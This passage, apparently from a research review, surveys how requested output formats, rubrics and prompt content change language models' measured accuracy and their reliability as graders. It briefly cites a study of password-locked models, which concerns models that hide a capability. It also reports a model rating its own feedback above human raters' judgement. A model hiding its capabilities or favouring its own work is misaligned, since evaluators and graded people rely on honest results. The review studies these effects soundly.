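| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

Trouble with the syntax does not seem to explain the loss. Enforcing the format raised the open-weight models' share of valid output from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%, compared with 61.5% in free text. The length of the responses is a better clue. The structured response was shorter than the free-text one in 71% of pairs, and the median difference was 162 tokens. Right answers became wrong most often where the length changed most, in either direction. The models seem to do less working, or different working, when it has to fit into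 a field. But Lee and colleagues sampled each answer only once, at a temperature of 1, so some right answers would have become wrong even if the format had stayed the same.

The scoring program can also make a format look worse than it is. An early scorer for MATH-500 looked for an exact mathematical match and rejected "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" where the key was "3,5,7". It made this kind of mistake more often with structured answers than with free text. Replacing it with a language model as judge reduced the average drop in score from structured formats on that test from 10.1 points to 6.6, so the scorer had caused about a third of the original drop.

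The requested format also affected writing. On a set of open-ended writing tasks, Qwen3 8B scored 51.5% when it answered in free text and 13.7 points lower when it answered in LaTeX. To check whether the markup itself lowered the judge's scores, Lee and colleagues removed it and had the judge score the remaining prose. The score was still 10.1 points below free text.

Most of the loss on reasoning tasks disappeared when the models answered in free text and were then prompted to put that answer into the format. Compared with one-step formatting, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened it in two. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before its visible response helped in 43 combinations and hurt in 11, but it did not help with writing.

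The two-step scores were sometimes higher than the free-text scores. OLMo 3.1 32B, for instance, scored 8 points higher on the science questions. The second prompt repeated the task, so a model could revise its answer or settle on one where it had been vague. Some of the recovery may therefore come from this second look, rather than from removing the format's harmful effect on the answers.

Three of the four closed models did little or no worse when the prompt requested a format without enforcing it. The fourth and oldest, GPT-5 nano, lost 5.2 points. Some models gained. When the prompt requested JSON, GPT-5.4 nano scored 13.5 points higher on the logic puzzles, apparently because the template made it work through the clues more reliably. Its large loss under enforcement comes entirely from formats other than JSON. With XML enforced, its MATH-500 score fell by 59 points, as it filled the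 answer field with remarks like "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." OpenAI may have trained the model on enforced JSON but not on other formats under enforcement.

### Separating the format from the longer instructions

A prompt that requests JSON is usually longer than one that doesn't, and long instructions can lower accuracy by themselves. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) controlled for this with an information-matched prose prompt, which asked for the same content as the JSON prompt but let the model write ordinary text under plain headings. The 1,774-character JSON prompt required the model to restate the problem, classify it, estimate its difficulty, list possible pitfalls, verify every step and suggest another method. An 82-character prompt told the model only to think step by step and give its answer.

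On 100 of the hardest problems from the MATH collection, the averages over three runs were:

| Model | Short prompt | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

Haiku 4.5 lost 8.0 points with the longer instructions and another 28.2 with the JSON format, for a total of 36.2. Sonnet 4.6 lost almost nothing, although the two models were equally accurate with the short prompt. Fan's explanation is that a model that can solve the problems easily has capacity left for the format, while one near its limit can't do both.

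For Haiku 4.5, though, most of the loss in accuracy came from a cap on length. Fan limited responses to 2,048 tokens, which cut off 49% of Haiku's JSON responses, and almost all of those were wrong. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, only 2% were cut off and accuracy rose to 84.0%, 4.7 points below its accuracy with the short prompt. Haiku was cut off so often because it writes long responses. On problems that both models solved with the short prompt, its median response was 665 tokens, compared with 94 for Sonnet.

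Under the larger limit, Haiku scored 84.0% with JSON, which is higher than the 80.7% it scored with detailed prose under the smaller limit. Fan gives no prose result under the larger limit, so the remaining 4.7 points could come entirely from the longer instructions rather than from JSON. GPT-4o mini is better evidence that JSON itself lowers scores. None of its responses hit the limit, a larger limit barely helped, and it still scored 19 points lower with JSON than with the matched prose.

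The size of the schema mattered a great deal. With only a reasoning field and an answer field, Haiku 4.5 scored 90.3%, compared with 86.0% for the short prompt in the same batch of tests, and GPT-4o mini scored 58.3%, compared with 59.0%. When the schema had room only for the answer, GPT-4o's score fell from 56.3% to 17.0%, much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did when it answered before reasoning. GPT-4o mini's score fell from 60% to 10% when it had to reply through a function call and wrote only the arguments.

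Sonnet 4.6 scored 93% with the large schema in the original batch but 60% and 63% in a later check, while its scores with the other prompts stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how Anthropic served the model. That is possible, but a drop that occurs only with the large schema is hard to distinguish from an effect of the format itself. The evidence that Sonnet can handle large schemas without scoring lower is therefore weaker than the three-run average suggests.

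Fan also tried a prompt that told the model to solve the problem in ordinary language and then write the JSON in the same response. Haiku 4.5 scored 82.0%, up from 54.3% when it reasoned inside the JSON, and GPT-4o mini scored 56.7%, up from 37.4%. But the JSON in this version also had far fewer fields, and a light schema alone removed the loss for both models, so it is unclear from this experiment how much the order contributed.

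### Do frontier models pay the tax?

Lee and colleagues conclude that the most recent closed models are largely free of the "format tax", the loss of accuracy caused by requesting a particular format. Fan replies that this only seems true because researchers test the models on problems they find easy. Fan's main evidence is a test of Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, where accuracy fell from 96.2% with a short prompt to 91.0% when the model was asked for JSON.

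That result is weak. Opus got ten problems right only with the short prompt and three right only with JSON, a net loss of seven. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.092, so if the format made no difference, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in eleven. If the same ratio held on twice as many problems, 20 to 6, the p-value would be about 0.009, so a larger test could show whether the fall is real. The JSON prompt also had longer instructions than the short prompt, and this comparison doesn't show how much of the loss came from the added length.

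On the GPQA science questions, Opus lost 4.0 points, with a p-value of 0.169. Pooling these questions with the AIME problems gives a p-value of 0.024, but Fan pooled them after seeing the results and labels the analysis exploratory. Adding a third test, on which Opus solved only 28.8% of the problems, raises the p-value to 0.17. Fan argues that a format can do little harm when a model already fails most problems. With extended thinking turned on, Opus scored 94.7% on AIME in JSON, and the remaining gap of 2.3 points was not significant.

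Both studies tested Haiku 4.5, and their results are closer than they look. Lee and colleagues found no loss of accuracy with simple formats and a limit of 8,192 tokens. Fan also found no loss with a simple schema, and only a small loss with the large schema once the limit was 8,192. The studies disagree about whether a simple format starts to reduce accuracy when the problems get hard enough. In *The Format Tax*, Haiku solved only 60.1% of the science questions in free text and did 2.0 points better when asked for JSON, which is evidence against such a loss. A large schema may still reduce a frontier model's accuracy on hard problems, but ten problems against three is too little evidence to establish this. Neither study covers newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2.

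### Small models, base models and a null result

The decoder seems to matter more for very small models. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on 1,000 simple problems each. When the prompt requested JSON without enforcement, 61.5% of the responses were valid and 19.7% had the right answer. With a minimal schema enforced, 100% were valid but only 11.0% were right. Accuracy fell most in two-step arithmetic, from 32.2% to 5.3%, possibly because a schema with only an answer field leaves no room for working.

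For software that needs valid JSON, those figures overstate the harm, because many of the correct answers given without enforcement were in objects the software would have rejected. The rate of answers that were both correct and usable was 12.0% without enforcement and 11.0% with it. One of the three models, SmolLM2, became more accurate when Ray enforced the schema.

A second test removes this complication. Qwen2.5 1.5B turned 200 requests for meetings into calendar entries, and all of its output was valid with or without enforcement. It got 91.5% of the entries right without enforcement and 48.0% with it. Nearly all the extra errors were in the length of the meeting. For example, a request for 30 minutes with Leo became an entry for 180 minutes, which a calendar program would accept because the entry is valid.

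The effect of a required format depends on a model's training as well as its size. Schall and de Melo (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, compared 11 models and found that constrained decoding often helps base models, while instruction-tuned models often get worse at generating text but remain stable on classification. They attribute the losses to the decoder forcing models out of natural language and into structured wording to which they assign lower probability. If so, a chat model's tendency to answer in prose by default also makes enforcing a format more harmful to its answers.

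Large open-weight models can also lose accuracy when asked to use JSON. *Effects of structure on reasoning in instance-level Self-Discover* (Gunasekara and Ratnayake, 2025) tested models on 200 maths problems, having them plan their reasoning either in plain text or in JSON written for each problem. Llama 3.1 405B scored 75.5% with text and 63.5% with JSON, and Mistral Large scored 76.5% and 67.5%. The JSON plans put the reasoning before the answer, so the order of the fields does not explain the difference.

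The main null result comes from Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), who report in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* that format had no causal effect on GPT-4o in 43 of 48 scenarios. They compared JSON, XML and YAML with free text on eight datasets and judged each of the 24 comparisons at two significance levels, 5% and 10%, which gives the 48 scenarios. For each comparison, they ran McNemar's test under several versions of the system prompt and combined the p-values.

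Counting each comparison once, two of the 24 were significant at the 5% level and three at the 10% level. Chance alone would produce about one and two, respectively. One of the three was a gain, with YAML raising accuracy on the last-letter task from 94.0% to 97.7%. So there is little sign that simple formats with a reasoning field and an answer field generally make GPT-4o less accurate. This fits the result in *Capacity, Not Format*, where GPT-4o scored 58.7% with a light schema and 56.3% with the short prompt.

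But these tests could have missed a sizeable effect, so "no causal effect" is too strong a conclusion. On a set of questions about running computer systems, GPT-4o scored 25% in free text and 33% in JSON, and the 8-point difference was not statistically significant. On other datasets it already scored above 95%, which left little room for a format to help. Yuan and colleagues found more effects in small models (in 7 of 24 scenarios) and no notable ones in OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers.

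### Reasoning in free text, then converting

An evaluator who wants to measure how well a model solves problems, but needs the results as JSON, can let the model answer in free text and convert the answer afterwards. Ray recommends the same approach with the phrase "reason free, constrain late". When Tam and colleagues tried it in 2024, the converted answers scored almost the same as free text for most of their models, although Llama 3 8B made some errors in the conversion.

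Converting a free-form answer into the required format takes a second call to the model and roughly doubles the number of tokens, so researchers have looked for ways to reduce this overhead. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) combines free reasoning and constrained output in a single response. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* has the model write an unrestricted draft and then convert it into the required format. Models that reason in a hidden scratchpad separate reasoning from formatting without any special prompt.

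If the answer has to come in one step, the evaluator can avoid the largest losses by keeping the schema small, putting the reasoning field before the answer field and setting a generous token limit. Counting the responses that hit that limit also helps, because a cut-off response can look like a failure of reasoning. Simple classification may need no conversion.

Conversion can introduce errors, so the evaluator should keep the free-text answers and compare a sample with the converted ones. Suppose 154 of 200 free-text answers are correct, but only 150 are correct after conversion to JSON. If the other four are right in the text but wrong in the JSON, the model solved those problems and the conversion introduced the errors.

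## Getting a model to grade against a rubric

A rubric sets the format of the grades, but it also describes a good answer and may include the correct one. If a model grades better with a rubric, the prompt may have brought out an ability to grade, or it may have supplied some of the judgments the model would otherwise have had to make.

### Four ways to ask about one answer

*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) includes a question from an introductory programming course. The question shows a short loop that goes through a list of whole numbers, x, and replaces every item equal to y with z. Students describe the purpose of the code in plain English without going through it step by step.

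Suppose a student writes "It changes all the y's in the list." This is true but doesn't say that they become z. The table shows four ways to ask a model about this answer. The prompts and outputs are invented, and each prompt would also include the question and the student's answer.

| Request | Prompt | Kind of output |
|---|---|---|
| An opinion | "What do you think of this answer?" | "Good start! You noticed that the code changes certain values. What do they become?" |
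| One score | "Mark this answer out of 4." | `3` |
| Scores by criterion | "Give 0, 1 or 2 for accuracy and 0, 1 or 2 for completeness. Return JSON." | `{"accuracy": 2, "completeness": 1}` |
| Scores by criterion, with the official answer | The same, plus "Official answer: It replaces every y in x with z." | `{"accuracy": 2, "completeness": 1}` |

A model asked for a single overall score has to choose its own standard, so two models could both give a 3 for different reasons. Naming the criteria settles which qualities count and how many points each is worth. A fuller rubric would also describe what each score means, for example by giving a 1 for completeness to an answer that omits the new value.

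The official answer supplies the content of a correct response. That may add little here, because a capable model can work out what the code does, but the official answer could determine the mark when a question depends on a fact the model doesn't know.

Prompts in real use often add several things at once. *Rubric-Based Assessment of Student Reports Using Small Language Models* (2026) describes a prompt that gives the model the role of a cybersecurity instructor, an explanation of the assignment, a rubric, and a sample report. The model then scores each criterion 0 or 1, with brief feedback, and returns the result in JSON. Simpler prompts produced quick responses that were not accurate enough, but we can't tell from this comparison which additions helped.

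### Feedback when nobody requests a rubric

Direct evidence of what models write in response to a plain request for an opinion is hard to find. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models' Educational Feedback in Higher Education*, Agostini and Picasso (2026) gave seven models a rubric with five criteria and a response template with a total score and a table of marks and comments. They say they asked for feedback "generically, in a non-structured way", as a teacher might, but their prompt requested the structure they received, so the feedback isn't evidence of what models do by default.

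*Students' Perceptions to a Large Language Model's Generated Feedback and Scores* (2025) had GPT-4o give feedback on physics essays and told it to leave out greetings, compliments and comments on grammar. The researchers may have added these instructions because the model tended to include all three by default, though the prompt also contained a rubric and an ideal answer.

The closest thing to a test is by Peyghambari Oskoui, Almousa and colleagues (2026), in *SEFORA*. They collected 564 drafts of college essays with instructors' comments, had models comment on the same paragraphs, and measured how well the comments matched. Their program splits all the comments into single points, scores the similarity of each pair from 0 to 4, and finds the best one-to-one matching. Precision $p$ is the total similarity of the matched pairs divided by the most that the model's points could have earned,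 and recall $r$ is the same total divided by the most that the instructor's points could have earned. The overall score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p + r}$$

which is 1 for a perfect match. The main prompt asked for the single most important comment on each paragraph.

| Model | With rubric | Without rubric | With rubric, any number of comments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.254 | 0.268 | 0.113 |
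| Mistral 7B | 0.277 | 0.278 | 0.159 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.312 | 0.285 | 0.179 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.316 | 0.288 | 0.136 |

Removing the rubric and the assignment description changed the score by less than 0.03 and slightly improved it for two models. Removing the limit on the number of comments cut the score by more than 40% for every model. Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues suggest that rubrics mostly cover whether an essay meets the assignment's requirements, which these essays usually did, while the instructors commented on things like voice and the development of ideas.

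Comments that don't match the instructor's can still be good. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier study in which a human assessor approved 90.1% of GPT-4's comments on aspects the instructor had not mentioned. Even the prompts without a rubric listed the kinds of feedback to consider, such as clarification and praise, so they were more directive than "What do you think of this essay?" Comparing prompts with and without a rubric shows that a rubric adds little to this kind of feedback, but the model's default behavior remains largely unmeasured.

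### Twelve judges and 24 exam questions

Grading experiments allow clearer comparisons because a judge can mark the same answer with and without a rubric. The most detailed experiment is in Lin's *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), which argues that inexpensive models can grade as reliably as expensive ones if they have an explicit rubric.

Lin took 24 open-ended questions from three Taiwanese national examinations. The questions covered eight subjects and were worth 1 to 25 points each. GPT-5.6 Sol had already extracted them and their scoring standards from the published exam papers. Lin counts the official answer as part of the rubric, along with any criteria and levels the exam board published.

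Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered the questions at low, medium and high reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it responds. This gave six answer sheets. Lin added an empty sheet and a reference sheet containing the official answers, to check both ends of the scale. The same six configurations then acted as judges and graded every sheet three times:

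$$6 \text{ judges} \times 8 \text{ sheets} \times 3 \text{ rounds} \times 24 \text{ questions} = 3{,}456 \text{ grades}$$

The empty sheet scored zero every time, and the reference sheet averaged 0.990 of full marks on the 16 questions that had an official answer. More reasoning effort raised Luna's answer scores by 0.143 of full marks, but changed the marks either model gave as a judge by at most 0.006. Six more judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each at the same three settings, gave nearly the same marks. The two most expensive judges agreed with each other slightly less than the two cheapest did.

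### The intraclass correlation

Lin measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between answers instead of differences between judges. Let $\sigma^2_a$ be the variance due to the answers, $\sigma^2_j$ the variance due to some judges being stricter than others, and $\sigma^2_e$ the variance due to the remaining disagreement. Then

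$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_a}{\sigma^2_a + \sigma^2_j + \sigma^2_e}$$

In practice, the evaluator estimates the three variances from a table of scores with $n$ answers and $k$ judges:

$$\sigma^2_a \approx \frac{A - E}{k}, \qquad \sigma^2_j \approx \frac{J - E}{n}, \qquad \sigma^2_e \approx E$$

Here $A$, $J$ and $E$ are mean squares, which measure the variation between answers, the variation between judges, and the remaining variation. A value of 1 means the judges are interchangeable. Two judges who rank the answers identically but differ in strictness get less than 1, because this version requires them to give the same scores. With full rubrics, Lin's six main judges reached 0.922 (95% interval 0.815 to 0.966).

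The ICC can be low even when judges barely disagree. Suppose the disagreement between judges has a standard deviation of 0.05 of full marks. If the quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 0.20, the ICC is $0.04 / (0.04 + 0.0025) \approx 0.94$. If the quality of the answers has a standard deviation of only 0.05, the ICC is $0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.0025) = 0.5$, although the judges disagree just as much.

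In one such case from Lin's results, the ICC was only 0.466 on six questions whose exam boards had published no criteria. The judges' marks for the same answer differed by 0.080 on average, about the same as on questions with detailed rubrics, but the judges gave nearly every answer the same mark. Most of these questions were essays or other free writing, so the missing criteria may not have been the cause.

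### Taking the rubric apart

Lin had the six main judges regrade the same answers to 12 questions with parts of the rubric removed, to separate the effect of the rubric from that of the question. The last column of the table shows how far apart the judges placed the six models' answers on the five questions where the answers clearly differed.

| What the judges received | ICC | Change in average score | Median spread between answers |
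|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full rubric | 0.880 | – | 100% |
| Official answer, no criteria or levels | 0.888 | +0.016 | 114% |
| Neither | 0.628 | +0.074 | 68% |

Removing the criteria made no measurable difference to reliability. Removing the official answer as well made the judges more generous and less consistent, and even the reference sheet fell to 0.957 of full marks. Reasoning effort also began to matter. Compared with the marks the judges had agreed on with the full rubric, Luna's were off by an average of 0.143 at low effort and 0.114 at high effort.

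The effect depended on whether a judge could work out the answer. On a mathematics question and one civics question, where a judge could, the spread between answers was 108% and 102% of its original size. On the questions where a judge needed the official answer to check a response, the spread fell to between 30% and 36%.

Some of the improvement from a rubric therefore comes from the information it supplies, not from a grading skill the model already had. On the mathematics question, the judges could tell good answers from bad ones without help. On the others, they needed the official answer, and comparing a response with a supplied answer is easier than judging it unaided. An evaluator who measured only the gain from the full rubric would combine the two effects, so the prompt's content matters when deciding whether it revealed an ability or supplied it.

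The experiment doesn't quite establish Lin's conclusion that the official answer accounts for nearly all of the effect. No condition kept the criteria and removed only the official answer. Detailed criteria often restate much of the answer, so they might have worked just as well alone. Three of the 12 questions, all writing tasks, had no official answer, and the judges graded each version only once.

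The largest limitation is that there were no human graders. The judges agreed with each other and gave sensible marks to the empty and reference sheets, but a judge that has the official answer can easily recognise a copy of it. On essays, the judges scored all six models within 0.04 of each other, whatever guidance they had. Without human marks, we can't know whether the essays were equally good or the judges couldn't tell them apart.

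### Can a model write the missing rubric?

If a model could write a good rubric unaided, a human-written one would add little that the model couldn't produce itself. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) tested this on medical questions from HealthBench, which come with criteria written by physicians. Without examples, Qwen3 14B wrote sensible but generic criteria. For a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgical unit, its criteria covered urgency and transfer but missed details such as working with the staff there while waiting for transport.

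About 56% of the physicians' criteria had no adequate match in the model's list. When the prompt included rubrics for similar questions, the figure fell to 41%. Scores based on the model's own rubrics had a rank correlation of 0.43 with scores based on the physicians' rubrics, and the best version that included rubrics for similar questions raised this to 0.55. Qwen3 14B is a small model, so a stronger one might need less help.

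Dhole and Agichtein also compared Qwen judges with no rubric, with general criteria and with criteria written for each question. The judges were best at preferring good responses to bad ones when they had criteria for the specific question. Very general criteria often led to ties because both responses satisfied them. The test was artificial, however, because the good responses came from physicians, while a model wrote the bad ones to satisfy rubrics for unrelated questions. This may have made the bad responses easy to catch with question-specific criteria.

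### The same judgement on a different scale

A rubric does not remove the effect of the rating scale. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, studied scale sensitivity, the change in a model's scores when only the scale changes. To compare scales, they convert each score $r$ on a scale from $a$ to $b$ into

$$z = \frac{r - a}{b - a}$$

so a 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 becomes 0.5 and a 7 on a scale from 0 to 10 becomes 0.7. If $N$ texts have converted scores $z_1, \dots, z_N$ on one scale and $z'_1, \dots, z'_N$ on another, the sensitivity is the average distance between the two:

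$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{|z_1 - z'_1| + \dots + |z_N - z'_N|}{N}$$

Five models rated texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 scales. The scales differed in the number of points (3, 5, 11 or 21), whether they allowed decimals, and whether they included negative numbers. Changing one of these features moved scores by about 0.10 on average and put roughly 20% of texts in a different category, such as neutral instead of positive.

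Rounding explains some of this change. If scores were spread evenly over the range, rounding them to three values would move them by 0.125 on average, close to the 0.146 that Jo and colleagues measured. Rounding to 21 values would move them by only about 0.013, but the measured change was 0.078, so the models were using the scales differently.

Half of the prompts included a rubric that split the quality into several dimensions, and the models scored each one before giving a final score. The other half asked for the score directly. Scale sensitivity differed by no more than 0.007 between the two kinds of prompt. A rubric should have helped if the models had been unsure what to rate, so the problem seems to lie in how they turn a judgement into a number. These rubrics contained no official answers, which don't exist for questions of tone.

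Toxicity ratings were the most sensitive to the choice of scale, with 29% to 40% of texts changing category. Toxicity runs from none to a lot, so a scale from −5 to 5 fits it badly. On such scales, the models seemed to treat 0 as "not toxic", although the prompt defined it as the middle. An evaluator who compares a plain request with a rubric should use the same scale for both. Otherwise, the effect of switching from marks out of 10 to marks out of 5 could be mistaken for an elicitation gap.

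### Judges can agree with each other and not with people

A clearer rubric can also make judges more consistent without making them more accurate. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five models grade summaries, medical conversations and chat responses that people had already rated. They then had Claude Opus 5.5 clarify the parts of each rubric on which the models disagreed most, without showing it any human ratings. As a control, Claude made the same kind of edit to other parts of the rubric.

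The table gives the results for SummEval, a set of news summaries rated by experts. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among the judges, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kendall's tau measures how closely the judges' ranking of the summaries matches the experts'.

| Rubric | Agreement among judges (alpha) | Agreement with experts (tau) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 0.577 | 0.501 |
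| Disputed parts clarified | 0.646 | 0.494 |
| Other parts clarified | 0.572 | 0.516 |

Clarifying the disputed parts raised alpha by 0.069 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092) but had no detectable effect on agreement with the experts. On the other two datasets, neither kind of agreement changed enough to meet the criteria Han and Kim had set in advance. They did not test whether the effects were close to zero, so a small improvement in accuracy remains possible.

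This is probably because an editor who can't see human ratings has to guess what an ambiguous criterion means. In the programming example, "completeness" might require the student to name the new value or only to notice that something changes. Either choice would make the judges agree, but the teachers might have meant the other one. A few human-marked answers would show which they meant. Lin's ICC of 0.922 calls for the same caution because it measures agreement among models only.

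Judges can also apply a criterion correctly but record the wrong verdict. One medical criterion required that a response not ask the user any follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that a response consisting of questions failed, then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna also marked it as met, without giving an explanation. This is another case of valid JSON with a wrong value, which a parser would accept.

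Rubrics may not stop models from favouring their own work either. Chen and colleagues compared feedback from OpenAI's o1 with feedback from nine teaching assistants. Three researchers and a language model scored the feedback on five criteria, including whether it identified a flaw and avoided giving away the answer. The model rated its own feedback higher than the researchers did. Lin found no such preference, perhaps because official answers left less room for it. But the experiment had only one main model from each company, so it could not separate a preference for a model's own work from other differences between judges.

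### When the rubric does not determine a winner

Some rubrics give a judge too little information to reach a verdict. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two responses to a question about how to get to campus. Response A describes walking and taking the bus and gives the cost, while response B briefly recommends one option.

| Criterion | A | B | Weights that favour A | Weights that favour B |
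|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Names two travel options | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions cost | 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.35 |

A wins by 0.70 to 0.30 with one set of weights, and B wins by the same margin with the other. If a rubric lists these criteria without weights, it doesn't determine which one wins, and a judge that picks a winner anyway has added its own value judgement.

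To see how often this happens, Pan and colleagues gave judges the exact result on each criterion, so the judges only had to apply a rule. A response won if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each response was better on something, the criteria conflicted and the judge had to report the result as undetermined. The prompt prohibited counting which response won more criteria. Six open-weight models, tested without reasoning, handled every clear case correctly but picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts. In 577 cases, a model picked the same response after the two swapped places, and it was always the response that won more criteria.

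With reasoning turned on, three models broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements. But reasoning can't supply weights that the rubric omits. GPT-6.1 Sol compared actual responses under a rubric that didn't specify the trade-off between criteria. In 29.8% of 400 conflicts, it picked a winner without stating the trade-off it had assumed. Examiners usually avoid this problem by setting the points for each criterion, as in Lin's exams.

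Fixed rules still do not guarantee agreement with a particular person, because people can apply the same rule and disagree about how well a response meets each criterion. Using only human ratings, Pan and colleagues predicted each person's overall preferences from that person's own scores on each criterion, with an error rate of 0.6%. The error rate rose to 28.8% when they used other people's average scores instead.

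### Tying marks to evidence and to human scores

Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, address several of these problems with a grading procedure called RULERS. A model first turns the human rubric into a checklist, which the software locks so that every text gets the same one. The judge then gives each item 0, 1 or 2 and cites supporting evidence from the text, which the software checks where it can. For each trait, such as organisation, the raw result is

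$$\mu = \frac{\text{sum of the item scores}}{2 \times \text{number of items}}$$

Scores of 2, 1, 2 and 1 on four items give $6/8 = 0.75$, which becomes a 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Finally, the software uses 200 human-scored texts to learn how to convert the judge's results into marks like those people give.

Hong and colleagues measured agreement with human scores using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement:

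$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} Q_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(U-L)^2}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is how often one rater gives $i$ and the other $j$, $Q_{ij}$ is how often chance would produce that pair, and $L$ and $U$ are the ends of the scale. Because the weights are squared, an error of two points counts four times as much as an error of one. These are the results with GPT-4o mini as the judge:

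| Texts | One score from the rubric | The same, adjusted with 200 human scores | RULERS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Argumentative essays (ASAP 2.0) | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.708 |
| Essays by learners of English (DREsS) | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.529 |
| Text written from data (WebNLG) | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.614 |
| Summaries (SummHF) | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.398 |

Adjusting the single score with human examples produced between a third and just over half of the improvement. The rest may not come from better judging, because RULERS adjusts several trait scores and can learn from the human examples how much weight to give each one, which isn't possible with a single score. The 200 examples are again information that the evaluator supplies.

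Removing the requirement to cite evidence lowered agreement on the argumentative essays from 0.708 to 0.683, a difference smaller than the standard error of the second figure. Citations let a teacher check where a mark came from, but it is uncertain whether they make the marks more accurate.

Simpler verdicts may also help judges match people. In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had three models check long research reports against expert-written criteria and compared their verdicts with those of nine human experts. They measured the match with macro F1, which averages the agreement on each type of verdict. The models scored between 0.53 and 0.57 with three levels (satisfied, partially satisfied and not satisfied), and between 0.72 and 0.76 with two.

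That comparison probably overstates the benefit. Sharma and colleagues collected three-level verdicts and afterwards counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". If a judge chose "partially satisfied" and the expert chose "not satisfied", the same verdict counted as wrong with three levels and right with two. Random guessing would also score about 0.50 with two equally common verdicts and 0.33 with three. An evaluator would have to request two-level verdicts in a separate run to find out whether they are easier to judge.

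Adding short examples to the criteria raised two-level agreement by only 0.01 to 0.03, but having a language model expand the criteria with qualifiers and examples lowered it by about 0.2. Han and Kim detected no loss when a model rewrote rubrics once, perhaps because they told it not to add anything new.

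## Deciding whether the prompt revealed an ability or supplied it

If an evaluator asks for the capital of Burkina Faso and adds "Hint: Ouagadougou", a correct response shows only that the model can copy the answer. Few elicitation prompts give away the whole answer, but many include part of what the test should measure. In Lin's grading experiment, for example, the judges became much less consistent without the official answers.

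In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) define a model as having a capability if it performs well under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not effectively provide the capability itself. In their example of translating single words from French into English, a prompt that tells the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not.

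Under this definition, many prompts fall between revealing an ability and supplying it. For example, a prompt might point out that French words ending in "-té" often have English equivalents ending in "-ty". This rule, which fits pairs such as "liberté" and "liberty", contains no translations, but it would help a model that knew little French.

### How much a short prompt can contain

Counting bits shows how much of an answer key could fit into a prompt. Suppose a test has 500 questions with four equally likely options each. Each answer takes $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits to specify, so the whole key takes 1,000 bits. A choice among 4,096 equally likely words carries 12 bits, and real English carries less because its words are partly predictable. A fixed instruction of 30 words therefore carries at most about

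$$30 \times 12 = 360 \text{ bits}$$

which is too little for the key. If the instruction somehow stated 180 of the answers and the model guessed the other 320, the expected score would be

$$\frac{180 + 320/4}{500} = 52\%$$

A perfect compression scheme could raise this to about 73%, but only if the model already knew the code. If a model scores 90% with such an instruction, most of its answers must come from something other than the instruction.

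The argument is weaker for small gains. Raising a score from 60% to 70% on a 500-question test means correcting only 50 answers. Identifying those questions takes about 230 bits, and picking the right option from the remaining three for each takes another 79, which adds up to less than 360. Nobody would write such an instruction by hand, but software that searches for high-scoring prompts could end up with one that suits particular questions. It is worth checking whether the author or the search had access to the answers, because an instruction written without access to the test can't contain them.

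The prompt could still teach a method. Suppose each question describes four hands in an invented card game and asks which one wins. The rule "the highest red card wins; if nobody has one, the lowest black card wins" is 14 words long and contains none of the answers, but it could raise a model's score from 25% to 100%. The model would be applying a rule that the prompt supplied. The counting argument therefore rules out copying but doesn't rule out instruction.

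A short prompt can also help by telling the model which task to do. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) treats the prompt as a channel of limited capacity and measures how much the prompt reveals about the user's intended task. "What do you think of this essay?" doesn't specify whether the user wants encouragement, corrections or marks. Adding "return JSON" removes some of the ambiguity by specifying the format, but two words are far too few to teach a model the rules of JSON.

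### Four controls

Evaluators can test what a prompt supplies by changing one thing at a time.

| Control | Comparison | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Equal information, no format request | The structured prompt against ordinary prose with the same advice and criteria | That the added information, rather than the format, caused the change |
| Removed parts | The full prompt against versions with a part missing | That the missing part was necessary for the gain |
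| New items | The same prompts on questions written after the prompt and after the model's training | That the prompt suited the old questions, or that the model had memorised them |
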